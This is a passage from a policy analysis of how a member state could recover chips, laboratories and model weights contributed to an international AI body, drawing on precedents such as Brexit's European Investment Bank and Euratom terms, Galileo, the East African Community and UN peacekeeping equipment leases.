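| Other chips, buildings and equipment | $36 billion |
| Cash | $10 billion |
| Model weights, at the cost of developing them | $20 billion |
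| Debts | –$10 billion |
| Book equity | $60 billion |

State A's gross price is 40% of $60 billion, or $24 billion, before any deductions for its debts or share of existing contracts.

State A's chips are recorded at $4 billion, although they were worth $10 billion on arrival. Straight-line depreciation spreads an asset's cost evenly over its expected life. If the body expects the chips to last five years and then have no resale value, it writes off $2 billion a year, or $6 billion after three years. Without depreciation, the body's equity would be $66 billion and the price of State A's share would be $26.4 billion. State A therefore bears $2.4 billion of the decline, and the other members the remaining $3.6 billion.

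The treatment of the weights has a much larger effect:

| How the body values the weights | Weights | Book equity | State A's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At cost | $20 billion | $60 billion | $24 billion |
| At zero | $0 | $40 billion | $16 billion |
| Independent valuation, while the model leads its rivals | $100 billion | $140 billion | $56 billion |
| Independent valuation, after rivals overtake it | $5 billion | $45 billion | $18 billion |

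The same holding in the same body could thus be worth between $16 billion and $56 billion. A model could realistically be valued at zero in the accounts, because most accounting standards treat research spending as an immediate expense and count development spending as an asset only if it meets certain tests. A body that charged all its training runs to the annual budget could own the best model in the world and record no asset for it. Intelsat's formula would not correct this, because it starts from the asset costs recorded in the accounts.

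The body would also struggle to pay. It has $10 billion in cash and owes State A $24 billion, while the remaining members' shares have a book value of $36 billion. It could borrow, ask those members for more capital or sell chips it needs for training. The remaining members would probably insist on instalments, as Intelsat did.

### Why book value could misprice a leading model

Book value was a reasonable price for a share in Intelsat. Its charges were meant to cover costs and pay investors a return that included an allowance for risk and was set "as close as possible to the cost of money in the world markets". Investors could not expect to earn much more than that, so a share was worth roughly the capital still recorded in the accounts. Book value is also informative for the World Bank, because its main assets are loans for known amounts.

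The value of a leading AI model has little to do with what it cost to train. If no one else had such a model, the body could charge high prices for access, and its members might gain military or scientific advantages. The body's accounts would omit those advantages, the knowledge of its staff and much of the value of having a head start. At $24 billion, the remaining members would then be buying State A's share for much less than it is worth.

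The error could also favour State A. If a rival released a better model, or someone stole the weights and published them, the body's $20 billion asset could lose most of its value within weeks. Accountants should write the asset down, but they may not do so until the next set of accounts. State A could give notice before then and claim a price based on the old figure. The World Bank's rule makes this especially easy because a member can leave on any day it chooses. Intelsat's three-month notice period gives accountants some time to revise the figure.

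The recorded value of chips can also differ from their market value. A new generation of processors could make three-year-old chips almost worthless while the books still list them at 40% of their cost. In a shortage, the same chips might sell for more than their recorded value, and State A might have to pay far more than its settlement to replace the computing power it had supplied.

The remaining members could also lower the price by changing the accounting rules. If they cut the expected life of chips from five years to three, State A's chips would be valued at zero when it left. That alone would take $1.6 billion off the price of its share, and applying the shorter life to the body's other chips would take off more. A charter could prevent this by fixing the accounting rules when members join and providing that changes made shortly before an exit do not affect the price.

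An independent valuation would avoid some of these problems, but the valuer would first have to decide what the buyer could do with the model. Weights are worth much less if the charter reserves them for members' research than if a company can sell access to them worldwide. The valuer would also need the body's confidential test results and training plans. State A would want its own experts to check this material, and the other members would have good reason to refuse if State A was leaving to build a competing model.

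## What happened when states tried to recover shared assets?

States that left shared arrangements have usually received money, kept the assets already on their territory, or received nothing. In the cases below, no court ordered the holder of a contributed asset to return it. The parties negotiated, and the outcome depended heavily on who held the asset and what they had already agreed in writing.

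In two of the cases, the Panama Canal and the internet's naming functions, a later US government wanted to reverse a transfer or considered doing so, much as State A's new government does. However, neither case involved a state leaving an organisation.

| Asset | Claim and legal ground | Who held it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in the European Investment Bank | The UK's stake as a departing shareholder, with no exit rule in the statute | The Bank | Capital repaid over 12 years, without profits or interest |
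| Nuclear material in the UK | Title, under the Brexit treaty | Operators and stores in the UK | Title passed to whoever had the right to use the material |
| Nuclear inspection equipment in the UK | Title, under the Brexit treaty | Euratom, on UK soil | The UK kept it and owed its recorded value |
| Galileo navigation satellites | Past UK payments, made in the expectation of full access | The EU | No known refund, and no secure access |
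| East African railways, ports and other joint services | Each member's share as a joint owner | The state where each asset stood | Division by percentage, with compensation |
| ECOWAS bodies and funds | Shares and property of three departing members, with no asset rule in the exit clause | ECOWAS, partly on the leavers' soil | Settled only in part |
| Panama Canal | US demand for return, based on fees and Chinese influence | Panama | Panama kept it |
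| Internet naming functions | US inquiry into reversing the handover, with no contract left to enforce | ICANN, a Californian non-profit | No reversal |

### How often states leave, and how often they return

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The count draws mainly on news reports and includes only formal organisations with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states.

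About half of the states that withdrew later rejoined the same organisation. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1980s, rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023. Its third exit takes effect on 31 December 2026. If State A might return within a few years, both sides have reason to prefer a reversible settlement. For example, the body could lease State A's chips temporarily instead of dismantling a data centre that State A may later want to share again.

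Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mostly as a bargaining tool, and mention calculations that states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. The other members of an AI body might therefore treat State A's demand for the return of all its assets as an opening bid for better terms.

A withdrawal can also bring down the organisation, in which case one state's claim becomes a division of assets among all the members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in an earlier working paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, that organisations ended after one in six withdrawals, and that the risk grew with the share of members leaving. Their 2026 brief finds no clear overall effect of withdrawal on survival, but a higher risk when founding members leave. State A, as a founder, could be left with no functioning body to pay it.

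These figures cover membership and not property, so evidence on what leavers got back has to come from individual cases.

### The European Investment Bank returned capital but no profits

When the United Kingdom left the European Union on 31 January 2020, different assets were treated differently. The European Investment Bank lends for public and private projects, mainly inside the EU. The EU's member states are its only permitted shareholders, so leaving the EU also meant leaving the Bank.

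The UK held 16.1% of the European Investment Bank's capital. According to the Bank, the UK had paid in €3.5 billion and promised another €35.7 billion if needed. The Bank's statute had no rule for a shareholder's departure, so the two sides had to negotiate one.

Article 150 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) requires the European Investment Bank to repay the UK's paid-in capital of €3,495,903,950 in 12 yearly instalments, with €300 million due each October from 2020 to 2030 and the remaining €195,903,950 due in October 2031. The article provides for no interest and rules out any other payment for the end of the UK's membership. *The European Union Finances Statement 2025* (HM Treasury, 2026) records the sixth instalment, which brought the total repaid to €1.8 billion by the end of 2025.

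The Bank's accumulated profits were worth far more than the capital. They stood at about €47.3 billion at the end of 2017, and a House of Lords committee calculated in *Brexit*, its 2019 report on the Bank, that a 16.1% share would have been about €7.6 billion. Capital and profits together would have given the UK about €11.1 billion, but it settled for less than a third of that.

David Lunn, a Treasury official, told the committee that the Bank was not a conventional organisation and that the UK had negotiated on the basis of its rights under the statute. The committee regretted that the government had given no "cogent explanation" for its position.

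The UK could fairly argue that its capital had carried risk for decades and helped earn the profits. The other side could answer that the Bank does not distribute profits to its members, so the UK lost no dividend it would have received by staying. HM Treasury describes a similar principle for the whole Brexit settlement, under which the UK receives the financial benefits it would have had as a member. That principle favours an organisation that keeps its profits, so an AI body that reinvested all its income could use the same argument against State A.

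Under the *Decision of the Board of Governors of the European Investment Bank*, the Bank moved some of its retained profits from reserves into the remaining members' paid-in capital, in proportion to their shares. This money, which the UK's capital had helped to earn, helped to replace the UK's contribution.

The delay also cost the UK money. At an illustrative interest rate of 3%, the 12 instalments were worth about €3.0 billion when the first fell due, roughly 14% less than their face value.

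The UK is still liable for its share of losses on operations the Bank approved before Brexit, up to limits that shrink as borrowers repay. If the Bank used €1 billion of its members' paid-in capital to cover those losses, the UK would owe about €161 million, which the Bank could deduct from the instalments it still owed the UK. The Bank itself decides which losses come from pre-Brexit operations, a decision State A would want an independent auditor to make.

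At book value, State A's 40% share of the AI body was worth $24 billion. Suppose the body's $60 billion of equity consisted of $45 billion paid in by members and $15 billion of retained profit. On the European Investment Bank's terms, State A would receive only its share of the paid-in capital, or $18 billion, in instalments averaging $1.5 billion a year for 12 years, by the end of which the chips it had contributed would have only scrap value.

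The UK received a much smaller refund for its share of the EU's stake in a related institution, the European Investment Fund, which finances small businesses. The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* gave the UK its share of the EU's paid-in capital in the fund in five equal yearly instalments from 2021. HM Treasury credited €6.6 million for this in 2025.

All of this was part of a larger settlement in which the UK owed the EU money. By the end of 2025 the UK had paid the EU €29.6 billion, net of what it and its organisations had received, including the Bank's instalments. A state in that position can bargain over one asset only by risking the rest of the deal. But a departing state may also leave without paying, as the United States did with the World Health Organization.

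### Nuclear material and inspection equipment

When the UK left the EU, it also left Euratom, the nuclear energy community that hosts ITER. Euratom is the Brexit case closest to that of State A's laboratory and domestic chips, because Euratom formally owned valuable and dangerous property in the UK.

Under the Euratom treaty, the community owns the enriched uranium, plutonium and similar material in its members' civil nuclear industries, but the companies and public bodies that hold it have an unlimited right to use and consume it. Ownership and use would be split in much the same way if a donor gave chips to an AI body and the body gave the donor all the computing time.

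Euratom's title to nuclear material in the UK ended with the post-Brexit transition period on 31 December 2020. Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* transferred the title to whoever had the right to use the material, and set no price. The British state therefore gained title only to material it already had the right to use.

After the change, companies in the remaining member states owned some of the material in the UK. Euratom can still require these owners to deposit the material in a store supervised by the European Commission, and it can make contracts to supply it to British or other foreign buyers. Exports to third countries need approval from the owner's home state. Location alone therefore did not determine who controlled the material. An AI body could insist on similar rights over chips located in State A but owned by companies elsewhere.

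The treaty had a different rule for inspection equipment. Euratom owned the equipment its inspectors used at British sites to check that nobody diverted civil nuclear material to weapons. Article 84 transferred this equipment to the UK, along with any associated debts and obligations, and required the UK to reimburse the EU for the value recorded in the 2020 accounts. The UK needed the equipment because it had promised to run an inspection system as effective as Euratom's.

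This is a sensible model for State A's laboratory. Moving specialised equipment out of a working site would hurt both sides, so the host keeps it and pays book value. The model would work less well for chips, whose book value can differ greatly from their market price.

Responsibility for waste came with the assets. The UK remains ultimately responsible for spent fuel and radioactive waste it produced that is now in an EU country. A departing member of an AI body could face a similar rule, such as a duty to secure or destroy copies of dangerous models.

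### Galileo: the UK paid and lost access

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system, a counterpart to the American GPS. Anyone can use its open signal. It also has an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces, the Public Regulated Service, which is designed to keep working when someone tries to jam or fake the open one.

The UK helped pay for Galileo's development through the European Space Agency. It contributed €240.3 million of the roughly €1.5 billion that this stage cost between 2000 and 2007, according to the minister Greg Clark (2015) in *Galileo System*. Later funding came mainly from the general EU budget, and EU law made the EU the owner of the satellites.

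In December 2017, British and EU negotiators agreed to exclude EU space assets from the financial settlement. In January 2018, two years before Brexit, the EU shut the UK out of Galileo's security-sensitive work, Lord Callanan told Parliament in 2020 (*Galileo System*).

In its *Technical Note* of May 2018, the UK government argued that it had agreed to leave its past spending out of the settlement "on the basis that the UK would retain full access", and that the two sides should discuss that spending again if the EU restricted access. This argument comes close to the strongest kind of unjust enrichment claim, in which a state pays for something specific and never receives it.

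The UK's position was weak because nobody had written the condition down. On space assets, the December 2017 report stated only that they were outside the settlement. Another paragraph let the UK take part in EU programmes until the end of the 2014–2020 budget, but did not guarantee access to a secure signal afterwards.

The UK also tried to bargain with its practical importance. It hosted two sensor stations in the South Atlantic and a backup security centre at Swanwick in England, and offered to keep hosting them in exchange for unrestricted use of the secure signal, the right to make receivers and a place in security discussions. It accepted that some decisions would belong to EU members alone. It also warned that excluding British companies could delay the programme by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to its cost.

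The EU did not agree. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, had already judged in May 2018 that the UK had little chance of a refund and was wary of reopening the wider exit deal to get one. On 30 November 2018 Theresa May, then prime minister, confirmed that the UK was pulling out, because its armed forces could not depend on "a system that we cannot be sure of" (Euronews, 2018).

How much the UK lost is uncertain. Merrick (2018), in *Brexit*, put its investment in Galileo at £1.2 billion, but later official answers do not confirm that figure. When asked what Galileo had cost the UK and how much it had recovered, Callanan (2021), in *Galileo System*, replied that the UK had paid into the EU budget as a whole, so nobody could assign it a share of one programme. He gave no figure for money recovered, but said the UK's average share of the budget between 2014 and 2019 was 12.3%. Applying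 that share to Galileo's projected cost of €10 billion, as given by the Centre for European Reform, yields about €1.2 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because the UK's share was different in earlier years. State A would have the same difficulty tracing cash it had paid into an AI body's common budget.

Replacing Galileo looked even more expensive. The government first estimated that a British system would cost £3 billion to £5 billion over ten years, and it set aside £92 million for design studies, according to an official answer on Parallel Parliament. Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Galileo System* that the UK armed forces instead have the secure GPS signal provided by the United States. State A might likewise depend on an ally's model after losing access to the joint one.

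According to the UK government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme*, British phones still receive Galileo's open signal after Brexit, but the UK cannot use the encrypted signal or help develop the system. Companies based in the UK cannot bid for Galileo contracts, though their EU subsidiaries can. Even the remaining members had to wait for the encrypted signal. Wall reported in *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* that Europe had missed its 2025 goal and expected to declare the signal operational in 2026.

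The outcome was different for Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. The UK agreed to rejoin it as an associate in September 2023, and British companies could again compete for contracts from January 2024. The UK could pay again to regain access it had lost when its membership ended, in a programme with fewer military secrets. State A could probably negotiate paid use of an AI body's commercial models more easily than access to its weights.

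In both the Bank and Galileo, the UK began to lose the benefits of membership before it left. The Bank lent €7 billion to British projects in 2016 and €932 million in 2018. The Lords committee thought extra checks on British borrowers could not fully explain the fall. A charter could require the body to maintain a member's access to models and computing time throughout its notice period, although other members would resist sharing their newest work with a departing state.

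### The East African Community kept its assets where they stood

Unlike Brexit, the end of the East African Community left no organisation that could pay. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had set up the Community by treaty in 1967, building on services that Britain had run jointly for them in colonial times. The three states jointly owned its corporations, which ran the region's railways, harbours, airline, and post and telephone networks.

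The East African Community broke up in 1977. Its members had quarrelled over how to share the benefits, Tanzania's socialist government and Kenya's market-minded one disagreed about economic policy, and Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to deal with Idi Amin after Amin seized power in Uganda. As the joint services fell apart, each government took over the property within its reach. Kenya launched its own airline, and Tanzania closed its border with Kenya.

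Locomotives, aircraft and ships could be moved far more easily than railway lines or harbours, so their location when cooperation failed depended partly on chance and partly on who acted first. State A's chips would raise the same problem if the body could move them between data centres shortly before an exit.

The three governments accepted Victor Umbricht, a Swiss diplomat and businessman, as mediator. The World Bank, which had lent to the joint corporations, supported his work. He had to establish what the Community owned and owed, value it, and find shares that all three governments could accept. The work took more than six years, during which Tanzania and Uganda fought a war that removed Amin from power.

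The three states signed the East African Community Mediation Agreement in Arusha on 14 May 1984. It gave Kenya 42% of the Community's net assets, Tanzania 32% and Uganda 26%. Each state broadly kept the assets on its territory, and compensation made up the difference. Uganda was the main creditor because it held less than its share.

As a hypothetical example, if the assets were worth $1 billion in total and $160 million of them were in Uganda, Uganda's 26% share would be $260 million and the other two states would owe it $100 million. This method avoids having to move railway lines, but the states then argue about valuation instead. It would suit State A and State B, which each have $5 billion of the body's chips in their territory.

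The East African method also favours whoever holds the assets while their value is being settled. Kenya and Tanzania could run their parts of the network for seven years before the amount they owed was agreed. Railways keep much of their value over seven years, but AI chips would lose nearly all of theirs. An AI charter that used this method would need a quick provisional payment, with the valuation dispute settled later.

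Employees did worse than governments. The agreement made each state responsible for the pensions of its own nationals who had worked for the Community, but former staff in Tanzania were still pursuing their claims in court decades later.

One shared institution, the East African Development Bank, survived. It had been part of the Community, but the three states gave it a new charter of its own in 1980. The 1984 agreement also committed them to look for new areas of cooperation, and in 1999 they signed a treaty for a new East African Community.

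### ECOWAS and the three Sahel states

The most recent case, still partly unresolved, is the withdrawal of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) on 29 January 2025. ECOWAS had suspended all three after military coups, and they formed a rival group, the Alliance of Sahel States.

The governments had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving at once. ECOWAS applied its treaty, which requires a year's written notice and holds a state to its obligations during that year. The withdrawal clause has no rule on dividing property or repaying contributions.

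The property question arises for both sides. The departing states had helped fund common institutions elsewhere, including a development bank in Togo. ECOWAS had a common asset in one of the departing states, the headquarters of its health agency in Bobo-Dioulasso, Burkina Faso.

Formal talks between ECOWAS and the three governments began in Bamako, Mali, in May 2025. In December 2025 ECOWAS leaders reportedly agreed that the three could stay in the development bank as members from outside the region. That would avoid a buy-out, because the states would keep their shares and the bank would keep its capital. By the end of 2025 the two sides had not published a general division of property like the East African one.

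An AI body could copy the idea by letting a state leave the joint development of models but remain a shareholder in the company that owned the data centres. State A would then have an investment to sell or keep, and the body would not need to find $24 billion. This works only if the drafters put the data centres in a separate company with its own membership rules, and if the remaining members trust State A as a fellow owner.

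### The Panama Canal

In the case of the Panama Canal, one state recovered an asset and another regretted giving it up. A 1903 treaty gave the United States control in perpetuity of a strip of Panama, where it built the canal. Panamanians came to resent the arrangement. Deadly riots in 1964 led the United States to open talks, and the two countries signed two new treaties in September 1977.

Under the Panama Canal Treaty, which expired at noon on 31 December 1999, the United States handed over the canal at that moment in working order, free of debt and without charge. A separate neutrality treaty has no end date. It keeps the canal open to ships of all countries, requires fair tolls and gives Panama alone military control of the canal's defence sites.

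Members of the House of Representatives tried to stop the transfer of the Panama Canal by arguing that the Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, so a treaty approved only by the Senate could not do so. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in *Edwards v. Carter* in 1978 and held that the president and the Senate could transfer the property by treaty. A future US government that wanted chips back from an AI body would therefore struggle to argue that the gift was void because the House had not voted on it.

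In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump complained about the Panama Canal's fees and about Chinese influence, and said he would demand the canal's return if Panama did not treat the United States fairly. He repeated the demand in his inaugural address the next month. Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, replied that the canal belonged to Panama and would continue to do so.

The US demand for the return of the Panama Canal had almost no basis in the treaties, since nothing in either one returns ownership to the United States. The Panama Canal Treaty had already expired, so the United States could not withdraw from it. By withdrawing from the neutrality treaty, the United States would have lost rights without regaining title. If Panama charged unfair tolls, the United States could complain about them. A condition that the Senate attached in 1978 lets either country use force to reopen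 the canal if it is closed, but under a further reservation, this gives no right to interfere in Panama's internal affairs.

American pressure nevertheless brought some practical gains. In April 2025 the United States and Panama agreed that US forces could train and exercise at sites under Panamanian control, while Panama kept the canal. State A might similarly do better to ask for computing time or inspection rights than to insist on recovering title it had given up.

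The United States held the Panama Canal, had a treaty granting it control in perpetuity and was far stronger than Panama, but it still gave the canal up. Panama had sovereignty over the territory and could make the arrangement hard to maintain. The treaties came 13 years after the riots, and the final handover came 22 years after that.

### The internet's naming functions

Computers everywhere need the same master directory of top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, for the internet to work as one network. The IANA functions consist of maintaining that directory and the central registers of numerical addresses and technical codes. From 2000, ICANN, a non-profit company in California, carried out these functions under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to authorise changes to the directory.

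The Obama administration announced in 2014 that it would end this role, and it let the contract lapse on 1 October 2016. Opponents in Congress said the government was giving away American property. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that a transfer of federal property was unlikely. Four states sued to stop the handover, but the day before it took effect, a federal judge in Texas refused to block it.

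In June 2018, under the first Trump administration, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked the public whether the transition should "be unwound" and, if so, how. The agency never reversed the transition.

The US government had no title to reclaim, because it had only held contractual authority over a service, and the contract had ended without an option to renew it. It could have asked ICANN to sign a new contract, or asked Congress to legislate, since ICANN is still an American company. But the directory matters only because the operators of the internet's root servers, some of them in Europe and Japan, choose to publish it. If the government had taken control by law, those operators could have switched to a different copy.

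Control over model weights could be equally hard to restore once several members hold copies. But unlike a small text file, AI chips and electricity are scarce, so an AI body would depend less on voluntary cooperation and more on whoever controlled its data centres.

### Possession, written terms and other leverage

Possession influenced the results more consistently than any other factor. The EU kept the satellites, the European Investment Bank kept its profits, and the East African states kept the property on their soil. Some states had to pay for what they kept. The UK owed book value for the inspection equipment, and Kenya and Tanzania owed Uganda compensation. The US, however, handed over the canal despite possessing it. A government can also take an organisation's property by force, as Nicaragua did with the premises of the Organization of American States in 2022, but that is little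 evidence of a legal right to do so.

Written terms helped when they covered the specific asset. The withdrawal agreement specified who owned each category of nuclear material and how to value the equipment. The UK's claim over Galileo rested on an assumption that the EU did not share. Even so, better drafting might not have won the UK a refund, because the EU might have rejected the clause or demanded something in return.

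These outcomes are easier to explain afterwards than they would have been to predict. There are only eight, and four come from a single negotiation between the UK and the EU. All are well-known disputes, so this set may leave out quiet settlements in which a state collected its equipment. None of the assets lost value as fast as AI chips do, and only the directory could be copied as easily as model weights.

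## How can a contribution agreement reserve a right of return?

State A could avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on the terms of return before handing anything over. The Vienna Convention's default rule applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so a contribution agreement can set different terms for chips, a laboratory, model weights and cash. Governments already use at least five arrangements that could serve as templates, though none was designed for AI.

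### Equipment on lease to UN peacekeeping

A government that sends troops to a United Nations peacekeeping mission usually sends their vehicles, generators and medical equipment too. It keeps title to this "contingent-owned equipment", and the UN pays to use it. The 2020 edition of the UN manual on contingent-owned equipment describes two kinds of lease. The UN maintains the equipment itself under a dry lease, and pays the contributor more to maintain it under a wet lease.

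The dry-lease rate spreads an item's value over its expected life and adds an allowance for accidents:

monthly rate = (value ÷ useful life in years ÷ 12) + (value × yearly accident allowance ÷ 12)

The manual values a four-wheel-drive ambulance at $77,687, with a useful life of eight years and an accident allowance of 0.8%. The owner therefore receives $861 a month, or $1,434 for also maintaining the vehicle.

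By the same formula, $10 billion of AI chips with a five-year life and an accident allowance of 0.5% would earn State A about $171 million a month. After three years, State A would have collected about $6.15 billion and still own chips with a book value of $4 billion. An AI body might prefer to deduct the rent from State A's membership dues. It should not also give State A shares in exchange for the chips, because it would then pay for them twice.

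The UN inspects equipment when it arrives, at least once every six months, and before it leaves. At the last inspection, the UN accounts for everything the contributor is taking and checks that no UN property is leaving with it. An AI body would need a similar check, since State A's engineers could pack the body's own chips along with the leased ones.

The contributor receives the full rate until its unit stops operating. It then gets half the rate until the equipment leaves or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first, unless the UN decides that the delay was outside the contributor's control. If a carrier hired by the UN delivers the equipment home more than 14 days late, the UN pays the dry-lease rate from the expected arrival date. The manual was unclear about whether broken equipment still earned the half rate, so the UN Secretariat's *Cease of Operations* (2025) proposed tying payment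 to whether the equipment works. Half the rate makes sense for trucks parked at a closed base, but it would be too little for chips that the AI body kept using throughout a notice period.

A state that keeps title to its equipment may still not get it back. In June 2023 the Security Council ended the UN mission in Mali (MINUSMA) at the request of the country's military government. Contributing countries could ship their equipment home, sell it, give it away or hand it to the mission, according to MINUSMA's *Insights into the Effective Management of Contingent-Owned Equipment*. They could not sell or give away weapons, armoured vehicles or aircraft. The UN Secretariat's *Disposal of Contingent Owned Equipment* (2025) attributes these limits to safety, security, customs and human rights requirements. An AI body might similarly restrict where a departing owner could sell its chips.

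That October, UN News' *Government urged to support safe withdrawal of UN Mission from Mali* (2023) reported that the mission was destroying vehicles, generators and ammunition that should have gone back to contributors or on to other missions. Movement restrictions had held 200 trucks in the city of Gao since 24 September, so they could not collect equipment from three bases further north. The Security Council had endorsed the unhindered export of the mission's equipment, but the trucks still could not leave. State A's $5 billion of chips in State B would face the same risk. State B should therefore sign the contribution agreement too, and promise export permits and safe passage.

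### The space station's special rule for Canada

The partners in the International Space Station own the elements they provide, under Article 6 of the 1998 Intergovernmental Agreement among the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European states. Attaching a module to the station does not change who owns it. The United States owns Zarya, the first module, because it paid for the module, although a Russian company built it and Russia launched it.

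The space station partners could have relied on agreements between their space agencies. According to *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014), they wanted a treaty partly because each had to commit billions of dollars over many years, which required explicit government support. The founders of an AI body would have the same reason to put the basic ownership rule in the charter and leave the inventories to contribution agreements.

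Article 28 lets a partner state leave on at least a year's notice. The partners must then try to agree on exit terms that allow the programme to continue. The article gives the departing partner no express right to detach its modules. Removing a module in orbit could also endanger the rest of the station.

The rule is stricter for Canada because the article calls its contribution, the robotic arm system that assembles and maintains the station, an "essential part". If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian elements, and must hand over the drawings, software, spare parts and tools that the United States requests. The two countries must also negotiate a withdrawal agreement. If that agreement transfers the elements to the United States, it must give Canada "adequate compensation". Canada has never used the clause, and the article doesn't say how to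 calculate the compensation.

So Canada owns its hardware, but in practice it could expect to get money back rather than the hardware. The other members of an AI body could ask for the same terms if State A's chips formed part of the main training cluster. State A should insist on a narrow definition of "essential", since an AI developer can find a use for almost any chip. The definition could be limited to hardware whose removal would stop a training run already under way, and apply only until that run ended.

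### Nuclear exports and return after a breach

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act (in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*) lists nine terms that U.S. agreements to supply other countries with civilian nuclear material and equipment must normally contain. One gives the United States the right to require the return of what it supplied if the other country sets off a nuclear explosive device or ends an agreement that provides for IAEA inspections. A change of government in Washington does not trigger the right, so a clause copied from section 123 would not help State A's new government unless another party had broken the rules.

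The rule does not apply to agreements with countries that already have nuclear weapons or to certain military agreements. The president can also leave out a required term that would seriously harm non-proliferation goals or endanger national security, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it.

The return right also covers special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, that the recipient produces using the American supplies. This is the closest precedent for a claim to models that an AI body trains from State A's weights. A separate term applies all the agreement's conditions to nuclear plants that the recipient builds with sensitive American technology, even if it supplies all the parts itself. But engineers can measure how much plutonium a reactor produces, whereas they have no comparable way to work out what part of a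 model is State A's if it descends from three members' weights and was trained on everyone's data.

A clause modeled on Section 123 could also give the AI body a claim against State A. Under Section 123, a country that cancels its inspection agreement may have to return what it received. Similarly, a member that left the AI body and refused further inspections might have to return chips and joint weights the body had supplied. State A would have little basis for objecting if it wanted a return clause of its own.

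A right to require return still depends on the holder's cooperation. For example, a government that has just tested a nuclear weapon may refuse to ship its reactor fuel to the United States.

### Refunds from a trust fund

The World Bank's *Administration Agreement* with the UN refugee agency, signed in May 2024, governs a trust fund for work on forced displacement. The Bank keeps separate accounts for the fund, though it may mix the money with that of other trust funds. Either the Bank or a donor can cancel that donor's proportionate share of any money the Bank has not yet committed to consultants, grant recipients or other third parties.

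Cancellation requires three months' written notice, but only commitments made before the notice arrives reduce the refund. The Bank therefore can't reduce the refund by signing new contracts during those three months.

Suppose State A paid $1 billion into a $4 billion fund for computing time, and $1.6 billion was still uncommitted when it gave notice. Its share is 25%, so it would get back $400 million. If it had waited until the body had committed all the money, it would have received nothing.

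A donor has little recourse under the agreement if the Bank refuses to pay. Despite the name "trust fund", the agreement excludes the duties that trust law would otherwise impose on the Bank. It also preserves the Bank's legal immunities and requires only that the two sides use their "best efforts" to settle disputes amicably. With a billion dollars at stake, State A should want firmer terms.

### Surplus land that returns to the government

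The US government gives or sells surplus property to local bodies for particular uses, and the deeds often provide for its return. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Public Contracts and Property Management*, requires deeds for public parks to say that land no longer used as a park reverts, in its existing condition, "at the option of the United States". The U.S. Code requires a similar option when the government gives away property for law enforcement or emergency services.

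The wording for some subsidised housing is stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Management Regulation* (2011), property that went to anyone other than a public body "must revert" if the new owner uses it for another purpose within 30 years, though officials can approve a new use after 20.

American property lawyers distinguish automatic reversion from a right to take the property back, which the former owner must exercise. Under an automatic clause, title can return before anyone notices the breach, though officials may still slow the process in practice. For example, when land given for education or health is due to return, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the government's property agency to review the proposal first.

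A clause that returned the assets automatically would suit an AI body badly. If any breach of the terms ended the body's title, State A could become the owner of a running data centre in State B, and liable for its electricity bill, without having chosen to. If State A instead had to exercise a right to reclaim the assets, both sides would have time to remedy the breach or agree on a price. That right would need a deadline, because the body could not plan its next training run if State A might demand the chips at any time.

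### When State A could demand its assets back

For State A, the simplest trigger for return is its own withdrawal, once that takes effect under the charter. State A would also want to recover its assets if the body closed or if it seriously misused them. The other members would probably refuse to return anything to a state they had expelled for misconduct, at least until it had paid for the damage.

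Someone has to decide whether misuse has occurred. Section 123 avoids most of this problem by using events that outsiders can see, such as a nuclear test. A secret attempt to adapt a shared model for weapons research would be much harder to detect. State A would want to decide for itself, as the US government does in the first instance with surplus land. The body would prefer to have its board decide, where State A could be outvoted. It would be fairer to both if an independent expert decided, with access to the body's computing records and a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

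Once the right arose, State A could have 90 days to use it. If State A did nothing, the body would keep the chips until the existing lease ran out.

### Which assets would come back?

The agreement should list each chip by serial number and location. To identify the exact version of the weights State A supplied, it could record their cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The parties should also decide what happens when a chip fails. If the body replaces it at its own expense, the replacement should belong to the body.

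State A also needs to protect its claim against outsiders. In many legal systems, a person who buys goods in good faith can sometimes keep them despite an earlier owner's hidden claim. The agreement should forbid the body from selling or pledging the chips and require labels on the equipment. State A should also register its claim where local law provides a public register for such interests.

The laboratory will probably have changed by the time State A leaves. If the body has spent $500 million on a new cooling system, State A should not get it for free. The clause could let the body take any added equipment that can be removed without damage and require State A to pay the remaining book value of the rest.

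The hardest part of the clause concerns models later trained from State A's weights. State A might ask for title to all of them, citing the section 123 rule on plutonium. But if every founder had that right, several could claim the same model, and none could use it without the others' consent. A more workable term would return State A's original weights and give it a permanent licence to use the descendants that existed when it gave notice. The body would keep title to the descendants and could continue to develop them. Even this could be too generous for a model with dangerous capabilities, so the founders might limit the licence to supervised access on the body's machines.

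Returning the original weights would also require the body to delete its own copy, and State A would need a way to verify the deletion.

### Price, notice and the right to keep using them

If State A had leased its chips, it would already have received rent and should not have to pay to get them back. If it had given them in exchange for shares, it should surrender shares of equal value. In the earlier example, State A's 40% share of the body was worth $24 billion at book value. If it took back its chips at their book value of $4 billion, the body would owe it the remaining $20 billion.

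The parties need to use the same valuation method on both sides of that calculation. Suppose a shortage had raised the market value of State A's chips to $8 billion. Counting them at that price would increase the body's equity to $64 billion and State A's share to $25.6 billion. If State A could take the chips at book value and still collect $20 billion in cash, it would leave with $28 billion, which is $2.4 billion more than its share.

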